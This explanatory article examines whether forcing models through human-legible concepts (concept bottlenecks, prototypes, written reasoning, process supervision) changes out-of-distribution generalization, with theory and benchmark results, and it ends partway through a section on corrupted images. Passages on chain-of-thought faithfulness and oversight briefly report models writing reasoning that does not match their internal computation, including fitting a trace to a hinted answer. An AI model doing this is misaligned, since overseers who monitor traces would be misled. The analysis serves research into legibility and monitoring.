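# Does forcing AI models to use human-legible concepts change how they generalize out of distribution?

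## What it means to force legible concepts on a model

Developers normally train a neural network on examples with correct labels and let the training procedure determine what the network computes between input and answer. Some training methods instead make the network work through concepts that a person can read, such as named attributes of a bird, comparisons with stored photographs, or written steps of arithmetic. Developers mostly use these methods so that people can inspect or correct a model. The restriction may also change how the model handles inputs unlike its training data. It could help by keeping the model from using a bad rule, or hurt by discarding information that the model needed.

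### Distribution shift and shortcuts

A training set is a sample from a population of possible inputs and labels, called the training distribution. Developers usually test the model on a randomly held-out part of that sample, so the test inputs do not differ systematically from the training inputs. Statisticians call such a test set independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. When test inputs come from a different distribution, they are out of distribution (OOD), and the change is called a distribution shift. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, sort shifts by what changes. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the right label for any given input does not. In a label shift, the classes become more or less common. In a concept shift, the relationship between inputs and labels changes ("concept" here does not refer to human-named concepts).

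In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset called Waterbirds by combining photographs of birds with photographs of places. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds in the training set appear against water and most landbirds against land; only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A standard image network reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images, but only 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. The same network classified at least 99.9% of the training images correctly in every group, so it had fitted the exceptions without learning a rule that covered new ones.

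The link between water and waterbirds is a spurious correlation, meaning that it holds in the training data but not in general. A shortcut is a rule that relies on such a correlation, or on some other unintended regularity, and so fails when the data change. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, explain why ordinary testing misses shortcuts. Many rules that fit the training images fail on an i.i.d. test set, but "look at the background" and "look at the bird" both work there, so only OOD data can separate them. In their toy example, a network learned to tell stars from moons by their position in the picture, and its accuracy fell to chance once position no longer predicted the shape.

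Geirhos and colleagues also suggest a reason to expect legible concepts to help. Standard training doesn't require a network's intermediate representations to be interpretable by humans, and this may bias the network towards overly simple features that work only on one dataset. Larger datasets have not removed the problem. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 15 large vision-language models 124 questions about real images that contained a misleading cue, such as an umbrella on a sunny day. No model scored above 37.9%, which is below the 40.7% expected from random guessing. The same models scored between 64% and 85% on ordinary questions from the same sources. The researchers drew the 124 questions from the errors of one of the models, GPT-4o, so the gap overstates how often such failures occur. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in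 Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) still treats background shortcuts as a problem in models of this type.

Experiments on legible models involve three kinds of shift. A spurious correlation can flip, as when every waterbird in the test set stands on land instead of water. Blur, noise or other corruptions can degrade the inputs; a common benchmark, ImageNet-C, applies 15 of these to standard test images. Or problems can become longer, or combine familiar parts in new ways. For example, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) trained language models on grade-school word problems and also tested them on pre-algebra. In all three kinds of shift, the right answer to a given input stays the same, so a good enough rule could still succeed. But the shifts need different remedies, since relying on the beak helps a model when backgrounds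 change but not when the photograph is too blurred to show it.

### Four ways to impose legibility

Legibility is how easily a person or a weaker model can follow and check a model's concepts or reasoning. Researchers measure it in different ways. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, require reasoning that is clear and easy to check. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, ask only whether a human can read and follow it, so confused or mistaken reasoning can get the top score. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, give a weaker model the opening part of a model's reasoning and record whether it can finish the problem. A model can do well on one measure and poorly on another. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B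 scored 99.7% for legibility on Emmons and colleagues' scale but ranked eleventh of twelve for usefulness to weaker models in Roytburg and colleagues' tests.

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) forces a network to use legible concepts through its architecture. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write it as f(g(x)). The function g predicts a set of concepts, which people named in advance, from an input x, such as a photograph. The function f then predicts the label y from those predicted concepts alone. Their bird model used 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, to choose among 200 species. A medical model used ten clinical signs, including bone spurs, to grade arthritis in knee x-rays. Each training example needs concept labels c as well as the final label y, but at test time the model needs only x.

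Koh and colleagues train the two functions in three ways. In the table, L_C is the penalty for wrong concepts and L_Y is the penalty for wrong labels, both summed over the training examples.

| Scheme | Training g (input to concepts) | Training f (concepts to label) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Minimise L_C(g(x), c) | Minimise L_Y(f(c), y), with the true concepts as input |
| Sequential | Minimise L_C(g(x), c) first | Minimise L_Y(f(g(x)), y), with g's predictions as input |
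| Joint | Minimise L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λL_C(g(x), c) over both functions | Same objective, at the same time |

In independent training, f learns from true concepts but is then used on g's imperfect predictions. Sequential training lets f adapt to those predictions. Joint training also lets the label penalty change the concepts, and λ sets how much concept accuracy counts. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network.

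The bottleneck also lets someone replace a predicted concept with the correct value and update the final prediction, which is called a concept intervention. On the x-ray task, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the root-mean-square error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a severity scale from 0 to 3. But whether intervention helps depends on how the model was trained. In a joint model with λ set to 0.01, the predicted concepts matched the true ones less well, and inserting the true values made the error slightly worse.

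A **prototype network** bases its decision on how closely parts of an input resemble stored training examples. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced the basic version, ProtoPNet, and tested it on bird photographs. The network converts a photograph into a 7-by-7 grid of patches and describes each patch with a list of numbers. It stores ten prototypes per species in the same form. For each prototype, it computes the squared distance d² to every patch and converts it into a similarity score, log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a small constant. The score is high when a patch almost coincides with the prototype and approaches zero as the distance grows. The network keeps only the score of the best-matching patch for each prototype. A final layer then computes a weighted sum of these scores for each species. In one example, a clay-colored sparrow scored 3.954 against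 a head prototype from its own species and 1.447 against one from a Brewer's sparrow.

Training has three stages. Gradient descent adjusts the patch descriptions and the prototypes together, with penalties that draw each image towards the prototypes of its own species and away from the rest. The developers then replace each prototype with the nearest real patch from its species, which gives people a picture to look at. Finally, they refit the weights of the last layer.

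According to *This looks like what?* (2025), researchers consider ProtoPNet interpretable because its last layer is a simple linear model, its decisions depend only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The architecture guarantees the first two properties but not that the prototypes are meaningful. The training data contain no labels for bird parts, so the human viewer has to infer that a prototype stands for "head", and the similarity score is computed from numbers that the viewer cannot read. In *This Reads Like That* (2023), Fanconi, Vandenhirtz and colleagues extended the method to sentences and acknowledged that it still relies on a black-box encoder to convert the input into numbers.

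**Written reasoning.** Developers can instead train language models on written reasoning. A chain of thought, or trace, is text that a model writes before its answer. Uesato and colleagues trained a model to imitate full solutions written by people, with one step per line, rather than only the final number. Roytburg and colleagues, however, describe current traces as mainly the product of reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. That reward puts no direct pressure on the text to be readable.

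Process supervision scores each reasoning step, given the problem and the steps so far, and adds up the scores. Outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the outcome reward as 1 if a checker accepts the answer and 0 if not. Outcome rewards are easy to obtain wherever an automatic checker exists, but they do not show which step went wrong. Step rewards show this, but they require more labelling and are easier to exploit when the designers specify them badly.

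To collect step labels, Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to mark the first major mistake in each solution a model had written. Every step before the mistake counted as correct and every later step as incorrect. The 1,560 solutions yielded 9,856 labels, which the researchers used to train a second model to grade new steps. They also class imitation of human solutions as process-based, though it trains the model on good steps supplied to it. Grading responds to the model's own steps, so it can penalise a correct answer that rests on bad arithmetic. The relevant property is trace validity, which is whether a trace is a correct derivation for the problem, whatever the final answer.

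In both written reasoning and process supervision, the legible part is text that the model writes, and this text may not match the model's internal computation. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two paths from the prompt to the answer, one through the written trace and one that bypasses it. A concept bottleneck closes the second path because f receives only concepts, but an ordinary language model leaves it open. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a model that received a hint that the answer was 4 and wrote an intermediate value of 0.8 because that value led to 4. Other models wrote a mistaken step but corrected it internally, so their answer did not follow from what they wrote. Emmons and colleagues expect the text to match the computation more closely on hard problems, where a model needs the written steps to succeed.

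### Output, meaning and dependence

Saying that a model "uses" a concept can mean several things, the weakest being that the model outputs it. For comparison, Koh and colleagues trained a multitask model that predicts bird attributes and species from the same internal features but through separate branches. Such a model can predict wing colour accurately, but editing that prediction does not change the species it predicts.

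A concept in the model may not mean what people take it to mean. If nearly every bird with webbed feet in the training set stands in water, a unit named "webbed feet" could respond to water and still achieve high concept accuracy. Koh and colleagues caution that a validation set with the same skew would not expose the error. The concept's value may also carry information about the label beyond the concept's stated meaning, which researchers call leakage.

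A decision depends on a concept if changing the concept would change the decision, and testing this requires an intervention. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, identified internal concepts that a language model's written reasoning shared with its direct answer, removed them, and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. They concluded that resemblance between the reasoning and the model's internal concepts cannot reliably establish that those concepts drive the answer.

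A concept bottleneck guarantees that the model's prediction depends on its concept units, but not that each unit represents the concept it is named after. With a written trace, the reader can usually tell what a sentence means but may not know whether the answer depended on it. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) points out that even a trace that reflects what the model relied on may be wrong. The distinction between dependence and meaning has practical consequences for OOD behaviour. If the "webbed feet" unit responds to water, the concept model will fail on land much as the ordinary classifier did, and the unit's name will suggest a plausible but false explanation for the error.

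### What a fair test needs

A concept model's accuracy after a shift means little unless it is compared with that of an unconstrained model trained on the same data, with the same architecture and tuning as far as possible. Koh and colleagues used an ordinary network with a layer of the same width as the concept layer. They also trained one without the narrow layer, which performed about as well, so the width was not distorting the comparison. They used this kind of control in their bird-background test, where bottleneck models made fewer errors than the standard network. Concept labels also complicate the comparison because they provide extra information. A multitask model receives the same labels but doesn't have to make its predictions through the concepts, so including one helps separate the value of the labels from the value of the constraint.

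Concept models should also be compared with other methods for improving robustness, because one that only beats a network with standard training may still be a poor way to improve it. Sagawa and colleagues trained a network to minimise its loss on whichever group of images it handled worst. Combined with early stopping, this raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 86.0%, compared with 60.0% for standard training. The method used no human-readable concepts, although it did require background labels during training.

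Researchers also need to report accuracy both before and after the shift. A model that falls from 70% to 65% has a smaller drop than one that falls from 90% to 75%, but it is less accurate in both conditions. Accuracy after the shift can also mislead on its own. In Yang and colleagues' SpuriVerse experiments, fine-tuning on misleading images raised one model's accuracy on unfamiliar shortcuts from 35.2% to 78.4%, but its overall performance dropped by 14%.

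### Why overseers care

Overseers want legible models because they cannot check every decision themselves. A radiologist who sees that a model has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur can correct the concept and see whether the diagnosis changes. Someone monitoring a language model can check its trace for signs of planned misbehaviour, if the relevant reasoning appears there in readable form. Kirchner and colleagues hope that training models to satisfy small verifiers will help people supervise systems more capable than they are.

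All of these uses matter most in unfamiliar conditions, since ordinary testing already covers the familiar ones. If concepts keep their meaning and their influence on decisions after a shift, an overseer can use them to notice a failure and perhaps repair it. Otherwise, the overseer may read "webbed feet", find it reasonable, and approve a decision that was based on the water. Emmons and colleagues warn that readable reasoning could disappear through changes to training rewards, or through architectures that reason in internal states instead of words. Developers now have to decide how much accuracy or efficiency to give up to keep reasoning readable, and the answer depends partly on whether legible models behave any better when the data change.

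## What theory predicts

### Concept error and rule error

After a distribution shift, a concept bottleneck model can fail for two reasons. The function g may predict the wrong concepts, or the function f may apply a concept-to-label rule that no longer holds. Let c stand for the true concepts of an input x, and y for its correct label. If the predicted concepts lead f to the same answer as the true concepts would, and that answer is correct, then the whole model is correct. This puts an upper limit on its error rate:

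P(f(g(x)) ≠ y) ≤ P(f(g(x)) ≠ f(c)) + P(f(c) ≠ y)

The first term on the right, the concept error, counts only the concept mistakes that change the answer. Many mistakes leave the answer unchanged. The independently trained bird model of Koh and colleagues got 3.4% of attributes wrong on ordinary test photographs, or almost four of the 112 attributes per bird, but still named the right species 76% of the time. The other term, the rule error, is how often f would fail even if every concept were correct.

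Suppose an ordinary network has error rate e on the same shifted data. The bottleneck model certainly does better if its concept error and rule error add up to less than e. If we ignore cases where a wrong concept and a wrong rule cancel out, its error rate is at least the larger of the two, so it can do better only if both are below e. For example, if blur raises the concept error to 30% and the ordinary network gets 25% of photographs wrong, the bottleneck model does worse however reliable its rule is.

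There is some reason to expect a lower concept error when a spurious correlation changes. Koh and colleagues note that several bird species share each attribute, so an attribute appears against more kinds of background than any one species does. They use this to explain why bottleneck models performed better in their bird-background test. But the argument fails for a concept that is correlated with the background, as webbed feet may be with water. Koh and colleagues also do not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust.

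The rule error can also grow, because the link between a concept and a label may be spurious. Koh and colleagues give the example of a knee swollen by arthritis. Swelling predicts arthritis without causing it, and a bottleneck model can rely on this correlation. Suppose that patients at a new hospital take anti-inflammatory drugs. Their swelling goes down while the arthritis remains, so the rule fails even if the model detects swelling perfectly. The case for bottlenecks therefore assumes that the relationship between concepts and labels holds after the shift. This assumption is fairly safe for x-ray grades, which radiologists assign by looking at signs such as bone spurs, but much less safe when the concepts merely happen to predict the label.

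### Missing concepts

The concept list may also leave out something that the label depends on. Most theoretical work assumes that it doesn't. In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) call this assumption completeness, meaning that the input carries no further information about the label once the true concepts are known.

A hypothetical example shows what happens without it. Suppose a group of patients have x-rays with identical values on all ten listed signs, but their arthritis is severe exactly when they also have an unlisted feature u. The function f has to give all of them the same grade. If 80% of the group have u in the training data, the best available rule is to grade them all "severe", which is wrong for 20% of them. At another hospital where only 30% have u, the same rule is wrong for 70%. An ordinary network that detects u in the image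 would avoid these errors, since the right grade for any given x-ray is the same at both hospitals. The bottleneck has turned a covariate shift into a change in the relationship between the listed signs and the grade.

Koh and colleagues suggest adding a side channel, a direct path from the input to the label that bypasses the concepts. This restores the missing information but weakens concept intervention, because the side channel may carry its own version of the concept being corrected. It also gives the model another way to use the background. The concepts are most likely to be incomplete when no expert checklist defines the label, as in most everyday image recognition.

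### Learning from fewer examples

Koh and colleagues also derived a result in favour of bottlenecks, for a simple statistical model. The input is a list of d independent, normally distributed numbers. Each of the k concepts is a linear function of the input plus noise with variance σ_C², and the label is a linear function of the concepts plus noise with variance σ_Y². The bottleneck model uses one linear regression to predict the concepts from the input and another to predict the label from the concepts. The standard model predicts the label directly from the input. A model's excess error is the amount by which its mean squared error exceeds that of the best possible predictor. As the number of training examples n goes to infinity, the ratio of the two excess errors satisfies

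excess error of bottleneck / excess error of standard model ≤ ((k/d)σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

The formula follows from how many coefficients each regression estimates. The standard model estimates d coefficients, and both kinds of noise disturb all of them, so its excess error is about d(σ_Y² + σ_C²)/n. In the bottleneck model, label noise disturbs only the k coefficients between concepts and label, which adds at most about kσ_Y²/n. Concept noise still disturbs the regression on all d inputs, which adds about dσ_C²/n. Dividing one total by the other gives the bound.

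For example, with ten concepts, 1,000 input dimensions, label noise of σ_Y² = 1 and much lower concept noise of σ_C² = 0.1, the bound is (0.01 + 0.1)/1.1 = 0.10, so the bottleneck has at most a tenth of the standard model's excess error. If the concepts are as noisy as the label (σ_C² = 1), the bound rises to (0.01 + 1)/2, or about 0.5. Using fewer concepts would hardly change either figure, because concept noise already accounts for most of the numerator.

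The bound concerns data efficiency without any distribution shift. In this setting the two models converge to the same linear function as the data grow, so with enough examples they would also give the same answers on any new input. The bottleneck model is also trained on concept labels that the standard model doesn't get. Koh and colleagues found the predicted gain in data efficiency on knee x-rays, where a sequential bottleneck trained on about a quarter of the data matched the standard model trained on all of it. On birds, the sequential and independent bottlenecks were less accurate than the standard model at every dataset size. The weakest assumption is that the label depends on the input only through a linear combination of the named concepts, which requires both that the concepts capture everything relevant to the label and that a very simple rule connects them to it.

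### Reasoning shortcuts

Concept labels are expensive, so some developers train models without them. A neuro-symbolic predictor combines a neural network that predicts concepts with a logical rule that turns the concepts into a label. People usually write the rule in advance, and the network learns from final labels only. Wrong concepts often still produce correct labels, so the rule doesn't force the network to give each concept the right meaning.

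In the digit-parity task, the input is a pair of handwritten digits and the label is whether their sum is odd. A network predicts the two digits, and a rule adds them and checks whether the sum is odd. The network is meant to map an image of a 7 to the number 7, but it could instead map every odd digit to 1 and every even digit to 0. The pair (7, 4) then becomes (1, 0), whose sum is also odd. The same holds for every other pair, so all the predicted labels are correct even though "1" now means "odd". A solution that gets the training labels right by using concepts with the wrong meaning is called a reasoning shortcut.

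*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) gives a more worrying example, in which a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that classifies pedestrians as red lights still makes the car stop every time it should. But if the same concepts were reused in an autonomous ambulance, which may ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance would drive at pedestrians.

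Their theorem gives the number of such solutions. Let β be the rule and g a true combination of concepts. A mapping α from true combinations to predicted ones fits the training labels perfectly if β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination in the data. Without green lights, the driving example has four combinations. Only the empty road is labelled "go", so the model has to recognise it correctly. The other three are all labelled "stop", so the model can map each of them to any of the three. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings, and only one of them gives the concepts their intended meaning.

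More data of the same kind would not reduce the count, which already assumes that all four combinations occur and that every label is correct. But if the model had a second task, following the ambulance rule in known emergencies, it could no longer confuse pedestrians with red lights, and only four of the 27 mappings would remain. The three shortcuts among them get the traffic light wrong only when a pedestrian is present, and in that case the light doesn't affect what either rule requires. The original task alone would leave just the intended mapping if the architecture let each concept unit respond only to its own concept.

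Marconato and colleagues state the general result in their 2026 overview: if a rule gives the same label to different combinations of concepts, even unlimited labelled data cannot single out the intended concepts. Most of this theory assumes that the network can learn any mapping from images to concepts. But real networks learn some mappings more easily than others, so a shortcut that is possible in theory may never appear in training.

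### Recovering the intended concepts and rule

Koh and colleagues' bottleneck models learn the concept-to-label rule as well as the concepts, which allows more shortcuts. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, counted the shortcuts in the digit-parity task with digits from 0 to 4 and found 64 when the rule was fixed and about 100,000 when it was learned.

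Learned rules also create a new kind of failure on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose the digits in each training pair are both odd, both even, or odd followed by even, but never even followed by odd. A model could turn even digits into 0 and odd digits into 1, then subtract the second from the first. This gives 0 when both digits are odd or both are even, and 1 for odd followed by even, so every training label is correct. But it gives −1 for even followed by odd, which is always wrong. If the correct rule had been fixed in advance, the same 0s and 1s would have given the right answer for those pairs.

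Bortolotti and colleagues prove that training on labels alone recovers both the intended concepts and the intended rule, up to harmless changes such as swapping the order of the concepts, if the model fits the data as well as possible and four conditions hold:

- Each input determines its true concepts without ambiguity.
- The true concepts determine the label without ambiguity.
- The model cannot become more confident in a label by hedging between concept combinations that point to different labels.
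- No shortcut that assigns one definite set of concepts to each true combination fits the training data.

They then tested whether shortcuts occur in practice, using F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine precision and recall. On predicting the sum of two digits, a task that provably allows no shortcuts, a bottleneck model trained without concept labels scored 0.98 on labels and 0.99 on concepts. On digit parity, the same type of model scored 0.90 on labels but 0.09 on concepts. Even a system given the correct rule scored 0.99 on labels but only 0.43 on concepts. So networks do learn these shortcuts, and label accuracy does not reveal them.

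The researchers also trained a bottleneck on the biased set of pairs and tested it on the kind of pair missing from that set, even followed by odd. They varied whether the model received concept labels and whether they trained its rule directly on true concepts.

| Concept labels | Rule trained on true concepts | Label F1, familiar pairs | Label F1, missing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.99 | 0.01 |
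| No | Yes | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Yes | No | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Concept labels alone were not enough because they determine what the concepts mean but not how the model combines them. The successful model received both kinds of supervision, as in Koh and colleagues' independent training. Its rule still scored only 0.69 when the researchers supplied the true digits for the missing pairs, so it had not fully learned the intended rule either.

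Less demanding remedies did not work as well. The researchers tried making the model reconstruct its input from the concepts, spreading its predictions evenly across concept values, and contrastive learning, which trains a model to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same image. None of these methods, alone or in combination, improved the quality of the concepts or the rule on digit parity, although contrastive learning did stop the model from merging different digits into one concept.

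The condition most likely to fail in practice is the absence of shortcuts. Ruling out every shortcut requires training data with enough different combinations of concepts, and a spurious correlation usually means that some combinations are rare or missing. Without full supervision, the guarantee is therefore weakest on datasets with spurious correlations, where people most want it.

### Composing written steps

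For written reasoning, the shift often consists of longer problems or new combinations of familiar operations. Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, analyse a model that has learned individual steps but has never seen the full task. At each of T steps, the model takes the text so far and adds k tokens, which are words or parts of words. The same predictor handles every step. Let R_i be the average loss at step i when all the preceding text is correct, and let B be the largest loss that a single prediction can incur. They prove that

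loss on the full task ≤ (Bk / log 2) × (R_1 + R_2 + … + R_T)

The proof bounds the probability of a first mistake in the chain. The model always writes the token to which it assigns the highest probability. If that token is wrong, the correct one had a probability of at most one half, so the loss is at least log 2 on that token and at least (log 2)/k averaged over the step. A step with average loss R_i therefore goes wrong at most a fraction (k/log 2)R_i of the time. The model reaches the correct answer if no step goes wrong, so the probability of a wrong answer is at most the sum of these fractions over all steps.

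Errors can accumulate in this way. If each step independently fails 1% of the time and no later step corrects the error, a nine-step problem fails 8.6% of the time, close to the 9% that simple addition gives. The multiplier in front of the sum is a bigger weakness. Under the researchers' assumptions, B is greater than log 4, so the multiplier exceeds 2k, which is 40 when each step has k = 20 tokens. The bound is then uninformative unless the model is almost perfect at every step.

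All of this assumes that only the combination of steps is new. If the steps themselves come from a different distribution, Liang and colleagues add another term for each step. This term, which may be large, is the largest gap between training and target loss for any predictor in the model's class.

They tested the theory on Atom-Task, a synthetic benchmark in which the model receives a string of Greek letters and a list of operations to apply in order, such as reversing the string, doubling each letter or moving the first letter to the end. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, either to write the result of each operation or to give only the final string. The three training sets each contained about 5,000 steps. The table shows accuracy in per cent on new problems.

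| Training problems | Writes steps | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | Yes | 91.8 | 63.1 | 36.3 | 22.3 |
| 1 step | No | 10.9 | 7.0 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| 3 steps | Yes | 99.3 | 95.7 | 88.9 | 79.3 |
| 3 steps | No | 75.9 | 30.2 | 11.0 | 5.1 |
| 3 and 5 steps | Yes | 100.0 | 97.9 | 94.0 | 90.4 |
| 3 and 5 steps | No | 51.0 | 26.6 | 12.2 | 5.7 |

Writing out the steps gives a very large advantage, which grows with problem length. The advantage also holds for new combinations. When the researchers included the reversal operation only in one-step training problems, the model that wrote its steps still solved 87.1% of nine-step problems, while the model without steps solved 5.5%.

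However, accuracy fell faster than a constant error rate per step would imply. A model that solves 99.3% of three-step problems should solve about 98% of nine-step ones if its steps stay equally reliable, because nine steps amount to three such problems in a row. It actually solved 79.3%. This is probably because the steps in long problems are themselves unfamiliar, with more operations remaining and longer strings produced by repeated doubling. The additional term describes this situation.

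What the model writes at each step also matters. Liang and colleagues removed the running list of remaining operations from the written steps, so the text no longer contained all the information required for the next step. Across the five versions with one operation left out of multi-step training, average accuracy on seven-step problems fell from 85.4% to 67.6%. Corrupting the training text had much less effect. When they altered or deleted parts of 20% of the steps in the three-step training set, the model scored 90.7% on seven-step problems, compared with 88.9% when trained on clean data. Random errors like these may average out in training, so swapping whole traces between problems is a harder test of whether content matters.

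The researchers also fine-tuned two models on 30,000 problems from MetaMathQA and tested them on a related benchmark of grade-school word problems, GSM8K. Llama2-7B reached 39.1% with written steps and 8.2% without. Qwen2.5-3B reached 79.2% with steps and 19.4% without, compared with 64.4% before fine-tuning. Training without steps therefore made Qwen much worse, probably because it stopped the model from writing out reasoning it could already do. That makes the comparison a poor measure of what step-by-step training adds.

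In a further test, the researchers chose training problems that differed from GSM8K in topic, number of steps or size of the answer. Accuracy hardly changed, staying between 36.6% and 38.7% for Llama and between 78.6% and 79.5% for Qwen. These runs are weak evidence that written steps protect against a distribution shift, because the training problems still came from the same family as the test and the researchers trained no matching models without steps.

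The theory covers supervised training on correct, observable steps and excludes reinforcement learning, which produces most current reasoning traces. The assumption most likely to fail is that a new problem breaks down into steps like those in training. Atom-Task is designed to meet this assumption, but a harder mathematics problem often needs a kind of step the model has not practised.

### Feedback on steps or on outcomes

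Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that process supervision has a smaller advantage over outcome supervision than it appears to, even though it shows which step went wrong. They consider a fixed collection of past attempts, each with H steps. Under outcome supervision, each attempt comes with only a total reward.

Their method converts totals into step rewards. It searches a set of candidate reward functions for the one whose step rewards, added up over each attempt, come closest to the observed totals. The learner can then use these estimated rewards as if they were real step labels. The danger is that the estimates may be wrong in ways that cancel out in the old attempts but not in the new behaviour that the learner adopts. For any new policy, meaning a way of choosing actions, Jia and colleagues show that the error in its estimated total reward is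 at most of the order of

H^(3/2) × √(C log(|R|/δ) / n)

Here n is the number of past attempts, |R| is the number of candidate reward functions, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. The coverage coefficient C is the largest ratio, over all pairs of situation and action, of how often the new policy reaches the pair to how often the past attempts did.

The result is surprising because older analyses compared whole attempts instead of single steps. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two options at each, past attempts chose at random, and the situation at each step does not depend on earlier choices. A new policy that always picks the same option at a given step picks it twice as often as past attempts did, so C = 2. But it produces its full sequence of choices about a million times as often (2^20), so a guarantee based on whole sequences would require far more data.

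Single-step coverage is enough because many paths lead to the same situation. If the estimated rewards were too high on some paths into a situation, the estimated rewards after it would have to be too low by the same amount for the total to be correct. But what happens afterwards does not depend on the path taken, so later errors cannot offset the errors on each path separately. Errors that cancel in the total must therefore be small both before and after the situation. Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision, up to factors that grow as a power of H, and that any gap seen in practice probably comes from the learning algorithms.

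The result does not extend to every setting. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) studied learners that collect new attempts as they train. Outcome feedback was again efficient under certain conditions on coverage and on the functions the learner can represent. But they also constructed a two-step problem, with a reward that depends on d features, in which the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with d if the learner sees only outcomes. Rewarding each step reduces this to about d²/ε², where ε is the acceptable shortfall from the best possible reward.

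Jia and colleagues also assume that the outcome reward equals the sum of the step rewards. Human step labels for mathematics break this assumption because they penalise mistakes that cancel out before the final answer. The theorem is about earning reward efficiently, so it does not imply that outcome supervision will produce valid traces.

Coverage is the assumption most likely to fail for language models, because the situation at each step is the entire text so far, and only one path leads to any given text. In the 20-step example, the last step would have a coverage ratio of about a million instead of two. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that for models that generate text token by token, their measure essentially reduces to coverage of whole attempts. The guarantee then no longer rules out a large advantage for process supervision.

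## Side-by-side tests of concept models under distribution shift

### Birds on shuffled backgrounds

In 2020, Koh and colleagues tested whether a concept bottleneck keeps a model from relying on backgrounds. To build a dataset called TravelingBirds, they cut the birds out of their 200-species dataset and pasted them onto photographs of places. In the training set, each species had its own kind of place. They shuffled the pairing for the test set, so a black-billed cuckoo that had always appeared on a forest path now appeared in a coffee shop. In Waterbirds, a few training images break the pattern, and methods like the one Sagawa and colleagues used concentrate on those exceptions. TravelingBirds is harsher because its training set has no exceptions for such a method to concentrate on.

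The table shows the percentage of birds that each model misclassified.

| Model | Ordinary photographs | Shuffled backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 17.5 | 62.7 |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9 | 48.2 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3 | 49.6 |
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0 | 48.2 |

The standard network was the most accurate of the four models on ordinary photographs and the least accurate when the backgrounds were shuffled. In that second test, the bottleneck models had error rates 13 to 15 percentage points lower than the standard network's, but they still misclassified about half of the birds.

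Koh and colleagues credit the attributes that species share, but a bottleneck model can still use the background as a shortcut. The attribute labels were noisy, so the researchers cleaned them by majority vote within each species. If most crows in the data had black wings, they labelled every crow as having black wings. Each species therefore has one fixed list of attributes. In the training set the background identifies the species, so it also identifies all 112 attributes.

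A network could thus predict "black wings" perfectly without looking at the bird, but only by recognising every kind of place paired with a black-winged species. If there were 60 such species, it would have to learn 60 unrelated kinds of place, whereas wing colour is a single visual property. The bottleneck probably helps because it makes the shortcut harder to learn than the intended rule. The bottleneck models still seem to have relied somewhat on backgrounds. They got about eight attributes wrong per bird on the shuffled backgrounds, compared with fewer than four on ordinary photographs, although pasted pictures may also be harder to interpret.

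The standard network is a fair baseline for architecture, but it had less information because it never saw the attribute labels. The multitask model did see them and had the lowest error rate on ordinary photographs (16.2%). Koh and colleagues left it out of the background test, so the result can't separate the benefit of the labels from the benefit of forcing decisions through the concepts. They call the test a toy experiment and say that any gain depends on the shift as well as the concepts. A bottleneck can help, they say, when the background is more closely tied to the class label than to the concepts.

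*Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models* (Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou, 2023) reports a broader positive result. Its model, coop-CBM, has an extra output during training that predicts the label directly from the features used for the concepts, but the final prediction still depends on the concepts alone. With an added penalty that separates the features of different concepts, the model reached 84.1% accuracy on ordinary bird photographs, compared with 82.3% for a standard network and 80.1% for a joint bottleneck. The paper also reports higher accuracy than black-box models under every shift tested. The standard network again had no concept labels, so this comparison has the same weakness.

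### Corrupted images

Most newer concept models start from a large pretrained encoder such as CLIP, an OpenAI model that converts images and text into comparable lists of numbers called embeddings. They score each concept by how well the image's embedding matches that of a phrase such as "hooked beak", or of an example picture, so nobody has to label concepts by hand. A final linear layer then converts the scores into a class.

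This design makes it easy to build a good control, called a linear probe, by training a linear layer directly on the embedding with the same images and labels. Any difference between the probe and the concept model comes mainly from the concept layer and how developers train the layer after it.

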